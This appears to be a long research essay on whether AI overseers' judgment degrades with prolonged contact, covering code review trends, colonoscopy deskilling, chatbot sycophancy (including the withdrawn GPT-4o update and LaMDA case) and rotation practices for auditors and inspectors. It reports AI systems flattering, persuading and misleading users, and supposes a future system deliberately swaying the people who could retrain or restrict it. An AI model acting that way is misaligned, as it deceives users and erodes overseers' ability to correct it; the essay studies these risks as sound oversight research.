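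Nearly all the human review that disappeared was review with written comments. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

Yet the quality of the code did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. This seriously challenges the view that reduced human review must do harm. The automated reviewers may have caught the problems that people used to catch, or the human reviews may never have caught many.

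There may also have been harm that nobody noticed. Developers reverse a change only when someone notices a problem, and fewer people were looking for problems. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and do not capture how hard the code will be to maintain. They also estimate that, by April 2026, developers' use of AI had increased bug fixes 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they could not tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. The results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but not against a slow decline.

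Workload seems a likelier reason than trust in AI for the company's reviewers having relaxed. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than the rest and took about 20% longer to get from first review to completion. Growing trust should have had the opposite effect. Workload can make reviews less thorough without changing anyone's opinion of the system, so a survey of reviewers' attitudes would not detect the problem.

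Public code shows a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, so some of the contributors are close to being overseers. A second person formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. Among people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. However, this group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so AI does not explain the whole difference between them and everyone else.

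*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that developers closed most pull requests written jointly by people and AI without any explicit review. Pull requests from people with no established role in the project went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. Ideally, newcomers' code would get more scrutiny, because they are less likely to know what the code is supposed to do. However, some developers may have read the changes without leaving a formal review, which the pull request records would not show.

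### Doctors who go back to working without AI

Records of code reviews show whether people checked the code, but not whether they could still do the work themselves. That ability can be measured in colonoscopy. Endoscopists, the doctors who perform it, look for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can become cancer. A standard measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In some clinics, an AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen.

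Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the system's introduction to 22.4% in the three months after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was almost 28 years.

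The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so other changes that winter could have contributed to the drop. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it, and the drop remained after adjustment for both. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may have missed mainly less dangerous growths, although advanced ones were too rare for a firm conclusion.

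In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to treating the result as a reason to retreat from AI. They distinguish automation bias, a failure at the moment of decision, from "skill reallocation", in which a tool does a task reliably, so people gradually practise it less and turn their attention to other tasks. A doctor who relies on the AI to spot growths might concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. That is a fair point about AI in general, but the Polish result concerns days when the AI was absent and patients relied on the doctor alone to spot growths.

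Another letter, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, suggests how the decline might happen. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was on, as if they were waiting for the AI's markers instead of searching for themselves. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials.

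A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies, so the differing results don't come from rival research groups.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
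|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 were experienced |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| Second measurement | While doctors still used AI on other days | After the AI had gone |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Rate before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Rate afterwards | 22.4% | 30.0% |

Pedersen and colleagues point to the timing of the second measurement. Doctors who switch between working with and without the AI may keep waiting for its markers on days when there are none, then lose the habit once the AI has gone for good. The effect would then be real but temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the AI. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and people are unlikely to lose a skill by having a tool they ignore. For these six doctors, the estimated odds of finding a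 polyp after the AI had gone were between 0.76 and 1.12 times the odds before it came. The Polish estimate was 0.69. If the two measures are comparable, the Norwegian result makes a lasting loss of that size unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one.

Other studies are also reassuring. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, discussed in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, detection without AI held steady. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors can improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, but it compared only six people.

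Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. If the Polish decline was real, it probably came from a change in how the doctors looked, which is closer to inattention than to lost skill. A software reviewer who uses an agent most days and occasionally has to judge code unaided is in a similar position. But an overseer has to find faults in the AI's own work, whereas a polyp detector helps with a search the doctor is already making. These studies did not test how well doctors caught the detector's mistakes.

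### How users rate conversations that may mislead them

Mistakes in rating can spread further than mistakes in reviewing, which usually affect one piece of work, because developers can use ratings to train the next version of the system. Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command 86% of the time. If a developer trained an agent on those decisions and counted each approval as a vote for the action, the training would favor the command. Ratings from chatbot users show a related problem, since people approve of a conversation because it has misled them.

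Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs about reality or lead them to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) posed a severe risk to beliefs, as when the chatbot confirmed a delusion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle posed at least a moderate risk of any of the three kinds, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software. The risk therefore seems lowest in software, where most overseers of coding agents work.

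These rates are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This test is lenient, since a classifier that rated everything "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether a person's judgment changed over weeks.

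The more important finding for training comes from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average where users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values or accepted a moral judgment that was not really theirs. Users thus seem to rate conversations lower when they notice a harm, but to rate some harmful conversations highly when they don't.

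The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Still, asking more of these users for feedback would not solve the problem, because someone who has come to believe something false has no reason to complain about it.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model passes this bias on. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited a harmful kind of deference, such as asking the chatbot to settle a moral question, and generated 32 answers to each. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best from groups of increasing size. The share of its picks that were harmful barely changed as the groups grew. That share would have fallen if the model had consistently scored harmful answers lower, and should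 have risen if it had simply copied users' ratings.

This is better than the raw ratings suggest, but it also means the preference model gave little protection. The prompts were artificial, and the model that judged the answers sometimes classified nearly identical ones differently, so Sharma and colleagues caution that the true effect may be smaller than the measured one. The test also used only one preference model, and other companies' models may behave differently.

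### The GPT-4o update and training since then

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how ratings can distort both a model's training and the decision to release it. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signals, and then released the update because trial users liked it, although some expert testers had doubts. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they may have caused the model's flattery.

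OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday its staff could see from public use that the model was not behaving as they wanted, a problem their checks before release had missed. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

None of OpenAI's tests before release measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and some were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance. The trial with users could hardly make up for this, because OpenAI judged the update partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had probably helped to make the model flattering. Allan Brooks made a similar mistake when he asked ChatGPT whether it was misleading him. The expert testers were the only independent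 check, and OpenAI overruled them.

In response, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, that it would refine its main training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. In a fuller account a few days later, it said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over problems of behaviour or personality even when the numbers looked good. It did not say it would stop training on users' clicks, which it still considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

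It is hard to say how much the promises achieved, and the *DelusionEval* results described earlier suggest that newer chatbots still behave in ways that lead to delusional spirals.

Training has also come to rely less on human ratings. According to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback remains central, but developers now often add artificial examples generated from a written specification or "constitution" for the model's behavior. A rule against flattery can counteract a bias that most raters share, which hiring more raters cannot do. Using written rules should also make any one rater's lapses matter less, but it gives more influence to the few people who write the rules and judge whether the model follows them. These people may spend longer with the model than almost anyone else.

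## Are trained overseers less vulnerable than ordinary users?

The people who write a model's rules and test whether it follows them usually understand how language models work, and their job is to find fault, so they should be less vulnerable than ordinary users. But most participants in the experiments on flattery and persuasion had neither that training nor that job. The evidence on trained overseers comes from a few individual cases and from studies that only partly fit the question.

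### The engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA seemed to be sentient. Google had assigned him to look for bias in LaMDA's answers on subjects such as religion, ethnicity and gender. He had relevant training. He told Futurism that he had worked with neural networks as a graduate student, for an unfinished thesis on language acquisition, and that he joined Google in 2015.

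Lemoine also describes himself as a Christian mystic priest, and his conversations with LaMDA went beyond the assignment. Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot has a soul* (2022) reports that he asked further questions about religion for his "own personal edification", and that one day LaMDA told him it had a soul. It also told him that it meditated, sometimes felt lonely and feared being turned off. In TechTarget's interview *Ex-Google engineer Blake Lemoine discusses sentient AI*, he says he began asking LaMDA for consent before each experiment. He also invited to his home a lawyer who talked to LaMDA and, by Lemoine's account, agreed to represent it.

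Google put Lemoine on paid leave for breaching confidentiality and fired him in July. In a statement included in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, the company said LaMDA had been through 11 reviews and called his claims "wholly unfounded". It gave violations of employment and data security policies, not his belief, as the reason for firing him.

Near the start of *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), the transcript he published, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA agreed. An agreeable model would probably have given that answer whether or not it was sentient, so the answer is hardly evidence of sentience. A second conversation that started from the opposite assumption would have shown how much LaMDA's answer depended on the way he framed the question. Later, acting more as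 LaMDA's advocate than its tester, he told it that the purpose of the conversation was to convince more engineers that it was a person.

Lemoine considered that he might be wrong, but he raised his doubts with LaMDA itself, much as Allan Brooks raised his with ChatGPT. He asked whether he was just projecting, and pointed out that LaMDA sometimes described things it could not have done, such as being in a classroom. When LaMDA wrote that its code would contain variables for its emotions, he answered that its code was mostly a neural network with billions of weights, and that nobody knew how to find feelings in it.

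### Was his judgment impaired?

Believing that an AI system is conscious does not prove that someone's judgment has failed, because there is no accepted test for machine consciousness, and people who have never had a long conversation with a chatbot also disagree about it. Lemoine says he asked the head of Google's Responsible Innovation team what evidence would change her mind, and that she replied, "Nothing. Programs can't be sentient." If his account is accurate, her view was no more open to evidence than his. How he reached his conclusion and whether he could still do his job matter more for oversight than the belief itself.

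He apparently could, at least in part. He told TechTarget that he had found a way to make LaMDA do things its developers had not thought possible, which is what a safety tester is supposed to find. He also says he designed experiments to prove himself wrong before passing his findings to a senior researcher. According to Futurism, he spent several weeks urging Google to run tests of sentience before he went to the press, and the company refused. Asking other people to test a belief is a good sign, though all of this is his own account, given after a public dispute with his employer.

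Other remarks suggest less caution. He told TechTarget that LaMDA's sentience was a "working hypothesis", but when a journalist from Dazed asked over Twitter messages whether LaMDA might be fooling him, he said he had slightly less doubt about its sentience than about the journalist's. In 2023 he wrote that Microsoft's Bing chatbot "might be sentient", although he had not tested it and was going by what he had seen online (Fortune, 2023). He also seems to have become attached to LaMDA. In a blog post he wrote while on leave, he told it he missed it.

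It is much harder to say whether months of contact caused any of this. Nobody recorded what Lemoine believed about machine consciousness before the assignment, and his religious views clearly influenced how he interpreted LaMDA's talk of a soul. Someone with different views might have had the same conversations and been unconvinced. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive.

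That is good evidence that most people with technical training did not react as he did, but it doesn't account for how long they talked to LaMDA. Testing a hundred engineers for an afternoon each would reveal little about how several months of conversation affects a tester. Lemoine was also not quite alone, since he says the unnamed colleague who helped with the transcript thought there was more going on inside LaMDA's predecessors than he did. And once he had lost his job, anyone at Google who privately agreed with him had a reason to keep quiet, even though the official grounds for his dismissal were confidentiality.

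The LaMDA case shows that technical training and an assignment to look for faults do not guarantee detachment, though a single case cannot show how often testers lose it. It also shows that a tester can become a system's advocate even when nobody designed the system to have that effect, and LaMDA was a weak model by today's standards.

### A founder who had studied attachment to AI

In *Surviving AI Psychosis*, Anthony Tan describes his own, more serious breakdown. Tan, a technology founder who had written his master's thesis on how people become attached to AI companions, started discussing philosophy with ChatGPT in September 2024. The discussions turned into a project to develop a moral framework that people and machines could share. The framework was meant to solve AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to follow human values and instructions. He worked on it with ChatGPT for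 an hour or two a day, and ChatGPT validated every connection he made. He came to think of the chatbot as a friend and colleague, and of himself as essential to humanity's survival. By December he was in a psychiatric ward, where he believed that a robotic therapy cat was plotting to kill another patient.

Tan acknowledges other possible causes. He had exams coming up, had not slept for a few days, had taken cannabis, and had been through a similar but milder breakdown before. He still thinks ChatGPT played a central part, because his delusions drew their content from months of conversations that began before most of these triggers. That is plausible, but the content of a delusion is weak evidence of its cause, as critics of the term "AI psychosis" have argued. Tan has also since founded a project to prevent such harms, which could have affected how he remembers ChatGPT's influence on him.

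Tan's account is especially relevant to overseers because he knew that a teenager had died after long use of a companion chatbot, but didn't connect this to himself. His own use was less emotional and felt like work. A tester who watches for flattery and romance could overlook the same process in an absorbing technical collaboration, particularly one about AI safety, which is what many testers care about most. Tan also told his friends about the project but gave little detail because he wanted to perfect his ideas first. They had little chance to find the flaws, though a friend and a roommate eventually got him to hospital.

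Technical knowledge does not make people immune to such delusions, but it could still lower the risk a great deal. A reader commenting on the essay argues that anyone with even a cursory knowledge of language models should be immune. Tan's case is evidence against this, as is the case of the woman who had worked with language models and went looking for her dead brother. Steven Adler's moment of doubt about whether ChatGPT could report itself is a much milder example. These cases don't show how common such problems are among people with technical knowledge, because they became public after something went wrong, and engineers who talk to a chatbot for a year without incident seldom write essays about it.

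### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Experiments on professionals could show how much expertise helps. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick logged 4,339 prompts and examined how GPT-4 responded when the consultants questioned an answer. It first produced more statistics to support its recommendation. If they pressed further, it apologised, complimented them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. It used a wider range of appeals the longer they persisted.

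The consultants were experienced at business analysis, so they are better stand-ins for overseers than most volunteers, but nobody had trained them to test AI. The study's main weakness as evidence about judgment is that it mostly describes what GPT-4 wrote. Walsh gives no figure for how often the consultants gave in or how often this made their recommendations worse. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* says only that the flood of material "could" lead people to override their own expert judgment. One of the researchers, Hila Lifshitz, concludes that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", which goes far beyond these findings.

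The reported size of the study also varies. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244. The two figures would be consistent if 244 people did the task and 72 of them tried to check GPT-4's answers. In that case, about 70% never challenged the model, which might be a bigger problem for oversight than what happened to those who did.

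The education writer Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. He adds that a business student might likewise defend an analysis against a professor. This is reasonable, since standing by an answer is a fault only if the answer is wrong. A model that abandoned every answer under pressure would be no more useful to an overseer.

An overseer needs a model that defends its right answers more often than its wrong ones. Suppose a model defends 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A consultant who thinks an answer has a 50% chance of being right should raise that to 54% after the model defends it, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54. The defence may run to several pages of figures and feel like much stronger evidence, but it adds very little unless the consultant checks the figures against another source.

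### When participants reversed an approval

A larger experiment from May 2026 measured decisions, but its participants were not professionals. For *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) recruited 429 people in Britain through an online research panel and kept 407 in the analysis. Most used chatbots at least weekly, but participants rated their familiarity with AI at 2.3 out of 5 on average. They read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts, and then decided again.

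Depending on the version of the assistant, between 38% and 44% of all participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it. More than half of those who had first approved it switched. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it, so random changes of mind probably explain little of the effect.

The switches were neither improvements nor mistakes, because Yazan and colleagues wrote the scenario so that neither side was right. They conclude that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. The design doesn't quite support this, because the assistant always spoke last and no group heard the same counterarguments from a person. Participants may simply have found the second set of arguments convincing, regardless of the source. They also had nothing at stake, whereas a reviewer who reverses a decision may have to explain it.

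The plainest version of the assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or references to the participant's job and hobbies made it less persuasive, and adding both made it about as persuasive as the plain version. An overseer who is on guard against charm might therefore relax with the plain version, even though it influenced people the most.

The other result is that people who rated themselves as more familiar with AI were more likely to end up rejecting the budget, even though they thought the assistant less competent. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people may have overestimated their ability to judge its advice, or may have followed the advice for strategic reasons despite thinking little of the assistant. They also mention research that tested AI literacy objectively and found instead that people who knew less were more receptive to AI. The two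 findings can both be right, because self-ratings partly measure confidence. Overseers are likely to know a lot about AI, which may protect them, but they are also likely to be confident in that knowledge, which may make them more vulnerable.

### Could a system win over its overseers on purpose?

GPT-4 and LaMDA may have had no aim beyond producing a likely or well-rated reply. Some AI safety researchers worry about future systems that have their own aims or are secretly trained to serve someone else's. Such a system would have a reason to influence the few people who can retrain it, restrict it or approve its release, and those people talk to it every day.

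Once an AI system has given its overseers years of surprising but correct advice, one more surprising claim will not stand out, so the system could mislead them without making them believe anything absurd. If it also summarises the documents they read, they may end up checking the claim against the system's own summaries. The overseers would also have to stay alert all the time, because the system would need to succeed only on the few decisions it was trying to influence.

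Sceptics reply that decision-makers already rely on technical advisers who know more than they do and often have an agenda, such as exaggerating the threats in their own field. Politicians sometimes trust these advisers too much or too little, but the advisers, though influential, do not control governments. Developers are also unlikely to let a system speak freely on questions such as whether it is safe or conscious. On this view, the real danger is that people will defer to AI because it is competent, not because it is extraordinarily persuasive, and this may need different remedies.

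The comparison with advisers seems right for systems whose users still do most of the important thinking, but it weakens as the system takes over more of that thinking. A minister can ask a second adviser with different training, loyalties and sources. If every department relies on copies of one model, the second opinion may come from the same model as the first. Whether the comparison holds therefore depends less on how eloquent AI becomes than on whether overseers keep independent sources and whether different AI systems would expose one another's falsehoods. The evidence so far doesn't settle either question. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI beat elite debaters at changing opinions, but the participants were members of the public and most of the effect wore off within months.

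Developers have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework and left it to usage policies and the written specification for its models. That September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Its definition concerned people misusing a model to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. This does not obviously cover a model that sways the few dozen employees who test it, because that can happen without anyone misusing the model. The same update also covered models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. A model could do that by winning over its operators, but one that weakened their judgment by accident would fit neither description.

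### What protects overseers, and what exposes them

Trained overseers are probably harder to fool than ordinary users about facts in their own field. There is much less reason to think they are better protected against mistaken beliefs about the system itself. Lemoine could explain that LaMDA was a network of weights, but he could not tell from this whether to believe what it wrote about its feelings. Practical knowledge seems more useful, such as knowing that leading questions produce agreeable answers and that a model's statements about itself are weak evidence. Even that knowledge has limits, since forewarned users in Chandra and colleagues' model could still become certain of something false.

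Colleagues can help only if they hear about a belief and take it seriously enough to examine it. Tan's friends heard too little. Lemoine told many people at Google, but he says one vice president laughed at him, and the person responsible for assessing his claims ruled them out in principle. Laughter may discourage someone from raising a concern again, but it gives them no reason to think they are wrong. A colleague could have given Lemoine evidence to consider by repeating his interview with the opposite assumption and showing him the result.

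Being assigned to look for problems also helps, though perhaps only while the overseer is doing that work. Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA had a soul through conversations he had out of personal curiosity, not through his assigned questions about bias. OpenAI's expert testers, by contrast, were looking for problems when they sensed that something was off about the GPT-4o update. A company that counts only its testers' assigned hours could therefore miss the conversations that affect them most.

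Long contact and confidence work against these protections, and overseers tend to have more of both than the public does. No experiment described here compares trained overseers with ordinary users under the same conditions. Researchers could do this by giving both groups the same model for several months and testing them at the start and the end on answers with known faults. They would also need to ask both groups what they believed about the model, because an overseer could still catch its factual errors long after losing the ability to judge whether it was safe.

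## Would rotating overseers help?

Rotation means replacing the person who oversees a system or organisation after a set period. If long contact with a system erodes an overseer's judgment, rotation could end that contact before it does much harm. It also brings in someone who has not yet made up their mind.

Rotation reduces each overseer's exposure to the model and brings in someone new to examine it, but an employer can get either benefit without the other. A tester who spends three months on different work and then returns has had less exposure, but nobody new has looked at the model. If a second tester joins the first, someone new looks at the model, but the first tester's exposure continues. It would be risky to wait until an overseer's judgment has visibly changed before rotating them, because separating psychiatric patients who share a delusion helps only some of them give it up.

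### How long auditors and nuclear inspectors may stay

Financial auditors judge companies that pay them, often for many years. In the United States, rules under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 require the partner who leads a listed company's audit and the partner who reviews it to step down after five years and stay away for another five, but the audit firm can stay indefinitely. The European Union limits how long both partners and firms can audit listed companies, banks and insurers. The main partners must leave after seven years and can return after three. The firm must leave after ten, although member states may extend this to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if it employs two firms jointly.

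A new audit partner takes over the same firm's files, staff and fees, so a mistaken view of the client can survive the change. A new firm is less likely to share that view, but it also knows less about the client. AI developers can similarly choose between rotating their own testers and bringing in an outside organisation.

Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants have a job more like an AI overseer's. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations them at a plant full time, and they usually live nearby. According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022), the agency discourages them from social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff. From 1997 it also limited them to seven years at any one plant.

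In September 2025 the commissioners approved an increase to ten years because the posts were still hard to fill (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, likewise argued that forcing inspectors to move every seven years made it hard to recruit and keep them. The agency's inspector general reports that NRC staff thought existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity over the longer stay (NRC OIG, 2025). The commissioners asked for a later assessment of how the change affects recruitment and retention, but their decision does not mention measuring whether inspectors who stay longer find fewer problems.

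The safeguards include a little rotation. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires resident inspectors to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, and requires managers to record each inspector's objectivity annually. It defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism", and a tester could also become too hostile to a model. Even modest requirements can go unmet. The NRC rated its measure of "objectivity through diverse experience" red for 2025, which it blamed on that year's government shutdown.

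Other agencies don't limit how long staff stay at one site. NRC's *Benchmarking* found that most of the Energy Department's representatives at nuclear facilities stay at one site for their whole career. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had recommended stays of three to five years, but it seldom enforced this limit and dropped it in 2022 to keep posts filled. None of the agencies in the comparison was concerned about objectivity. These findings are weak evidence against rotation, because the comparison covers policies and staffing, not how many faults long-serving inspectors miss.

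### What happens when the same inspector returns

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The auditors worked for a large private company and checked for violations such as child labour, excessive hours and blocked fire exits. When a team included someone who had audited the factory before, it reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5.

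Factories also tend to improve between audits, which could make returning auditors look lenient. Auditors found nearly three fewer violations at a factory's fourth audit than at its first, regardless of who carried it out. Short and her co-authors adjusted for this and compared each factory only with itself. The company told them that it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably wasn't sending familiar auditors to the better factories. The effect is therefore fairly credible, but small. Auditors found 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agents paid for the audit than when the buyer did, which is twice the effect of sending a returning auditor.

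A returning auditor may have grown friendly with the managers, or may look where they found problems last time. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) studied restaurant inspections in Florida and found that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on their second visit, after adjustment for how strict each inspector was. They favour the explanation that inspectors pay more attention on a first visit. If so, a newcomer's advantage could start to fade after that visit.

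A newcomer might write up trivial violations, so finding more of them is not always better. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) used a more meaningful outcome, whether a plant's products were later recalled. It studied medical device plants and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigators who inspect them. Compared with the risk after an investigator's first visit to a plant, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third. Inspection results predicted recalls reliably at first, but less so as the investigator gained experience of the plant.

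The study covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* shows the same pattern among routine inspections alone. This makes it less likely that the pattern arises because the FDA sends the same investigator back to plants with known problems, which would have more recalls anyway. The appendix also shows that returning investigators were about as likely as newcomers to give a plant the most serious rating, so obvious leniency does not explain the result. Returning investigators may have become worse at telling good plants from bad ones. Another explanation, which Siemsen offers in INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), is that plants relax their standards once managers know the investigator.

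Even if a reviewer stays as careful as ever, an AI agent that remembers earlier sessions, or one that a developer trains on the reviewer's approvals, could increasingly produce the kinds of work that reviewer lets through. A new reviewer with different blind spots might notice problems the first one missed.

These studies do not support any particular limit in years. The problems appeared by the second or third visit, whereas the rules allow five to ten years. But each device plant was inspected only about twice in seven years, so an investigator's third visit might come long after the first. A nuclear inspector is at the plant every working day, and a tester may exchange hundreds of messages with a model in a day. It is unclear whether an overseer's assignment should be limited by years, sessions or hours of contact.

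### What newcomers miss

In the factory audits, teams also reported more violations the longer their most senior member had worked for the auditing company, though each additional year added less. By the study's estimates, a team whose most senior member had been there one year would report about a sixth fewer violations than a team whose most senior member had been there five. That difference is several times larger than the 4% increase from sending people who had not seen the factory before.

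So a company that wants a fresh view could have two veterans exchange factories. It should not replace a veteran with a beginner, because that would lose general experience. Training helps too. Two more courses for a team's best-trained member were associated with nearly as many extra violations found as using a team with no returning auditor. However, people who stay in the job or take more courses may have been better auditors to begin with, so these figures probably overstate what experience and training add.

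Exchanging veterans between sites still gives up what they know about their own site, and this could be a serious loss in AI testing. OpenAI's expert testers sensed that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, probably because they knew how earlier versions behaved. Someone new to the model might have found its flattery normal. A newcomer may also waste time on oddities that an experienced tester knows are harmless.

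Alternating overseers might preserve most of this knowledge. In the device study, recall risk was higher when an investigator inspected the same plant twice in a row, but lower when a colleague inspected it between the two visits. An investigator who returns after a colleague's visit knows the plant but may be less set in their view of it, and the plant has had to satisfy someone else in the meantime. This finding is less certain than the main result because only 423 of the 1,570 return visits followed a colleague's inspection. It suggests that two testers who take turns with a model could do better than a single permanent tester or a constant stream of new ones.

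Ball and his co-authors estimate that the FDA could prevent about 100 device recalls a year, or 20%, by rotating its investigators, at an added travel cost of $800,000. That would be cheap at about $8,000 per recall, but the estimate is projected from past inspections and leaves out the cost of finding enough investigators. The nuclear agency's experience shows how hard that can be. NRC (1997) found that the agency's resident inspectors had less experience on average than in the past, and that the share leaving the programme had risen in each of the previous four years. In 2025, seven of its resident offices were less than 90% staffed, and a plant is probably safer with an inspector who has stayed too long than with none.

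AI developers would have lower moving costs, since a tester can usually switch models without leaving their desk. They could still run short of people, especially for work that takes rare expertise, such as judging whether a model's advice on biology is dangerous. If only three people in a company can do that job, the first will soon have to rotate back in.

### Replacing the user in the Bayesian model

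Chandra and colleagues' model of sycophancy can show why the handover between overseers matters. They did not simulate replacing the user, but the effect is easy to calculate from their settings. A naive user, who assumes the bot is impartial and starts undecided, needs at least twelve replies in favour of the false answer to reach 99% confidence in it, which counts as a delusional spiral. Replacing the user after eleven replies would therefore make a spiral impossible, provided that each newcomer started at 50%.

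This sounds better than it is, because a user who leaves after eleven such replies is already 98.9% sure of a falsehood, which is hardly safer than 99.2%. It is more useful to compare the beliefs people hold when they leave. Suppose the bot tells only the truth but always picks the facts that suit the user. Short assignments then produce more wrong opinions but far fewer firm ones. About 15% of naive users who stay for 100 rounds become certain of the false answer, and most of the others settle on the true one. Of those who leave after eleven rounds, about 25% lean towards the false answer, but only about 4% are more than 90% sure of it.

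Rotation also has a drawback when the bot is impartial, because replacing users early gives them too little time to learn the truth. About 25% of users lean towards the false answer after eleven rounds with an impartial bot, but only about 2% do after 100.

All of this assumes that newcomers start undecided. If they adopt some of their predecessor's confidence, they have less far to go.

| Newcomer's starting confidence in the false answer | Consecutive supporting replies needed to pass 99% |
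|---|---|
| 50% | 12 |
| 75% | 9 |
| 90% | 6 |
| 95% | 5 |
| 98.9% | 1 |

A newcomer who reads "we have tested this model thoroughly and it is honest" in their predecessor's notes and becomes 90% confident needs only half as many replies as someone who starts undecided. They are also past 71% confidence, the point beyond which a truthful flatterer can be expected to lead a naive user further from the truth if the claim is false. A newcomer who accepts the notes completely is continuing the predecessor's conversation.

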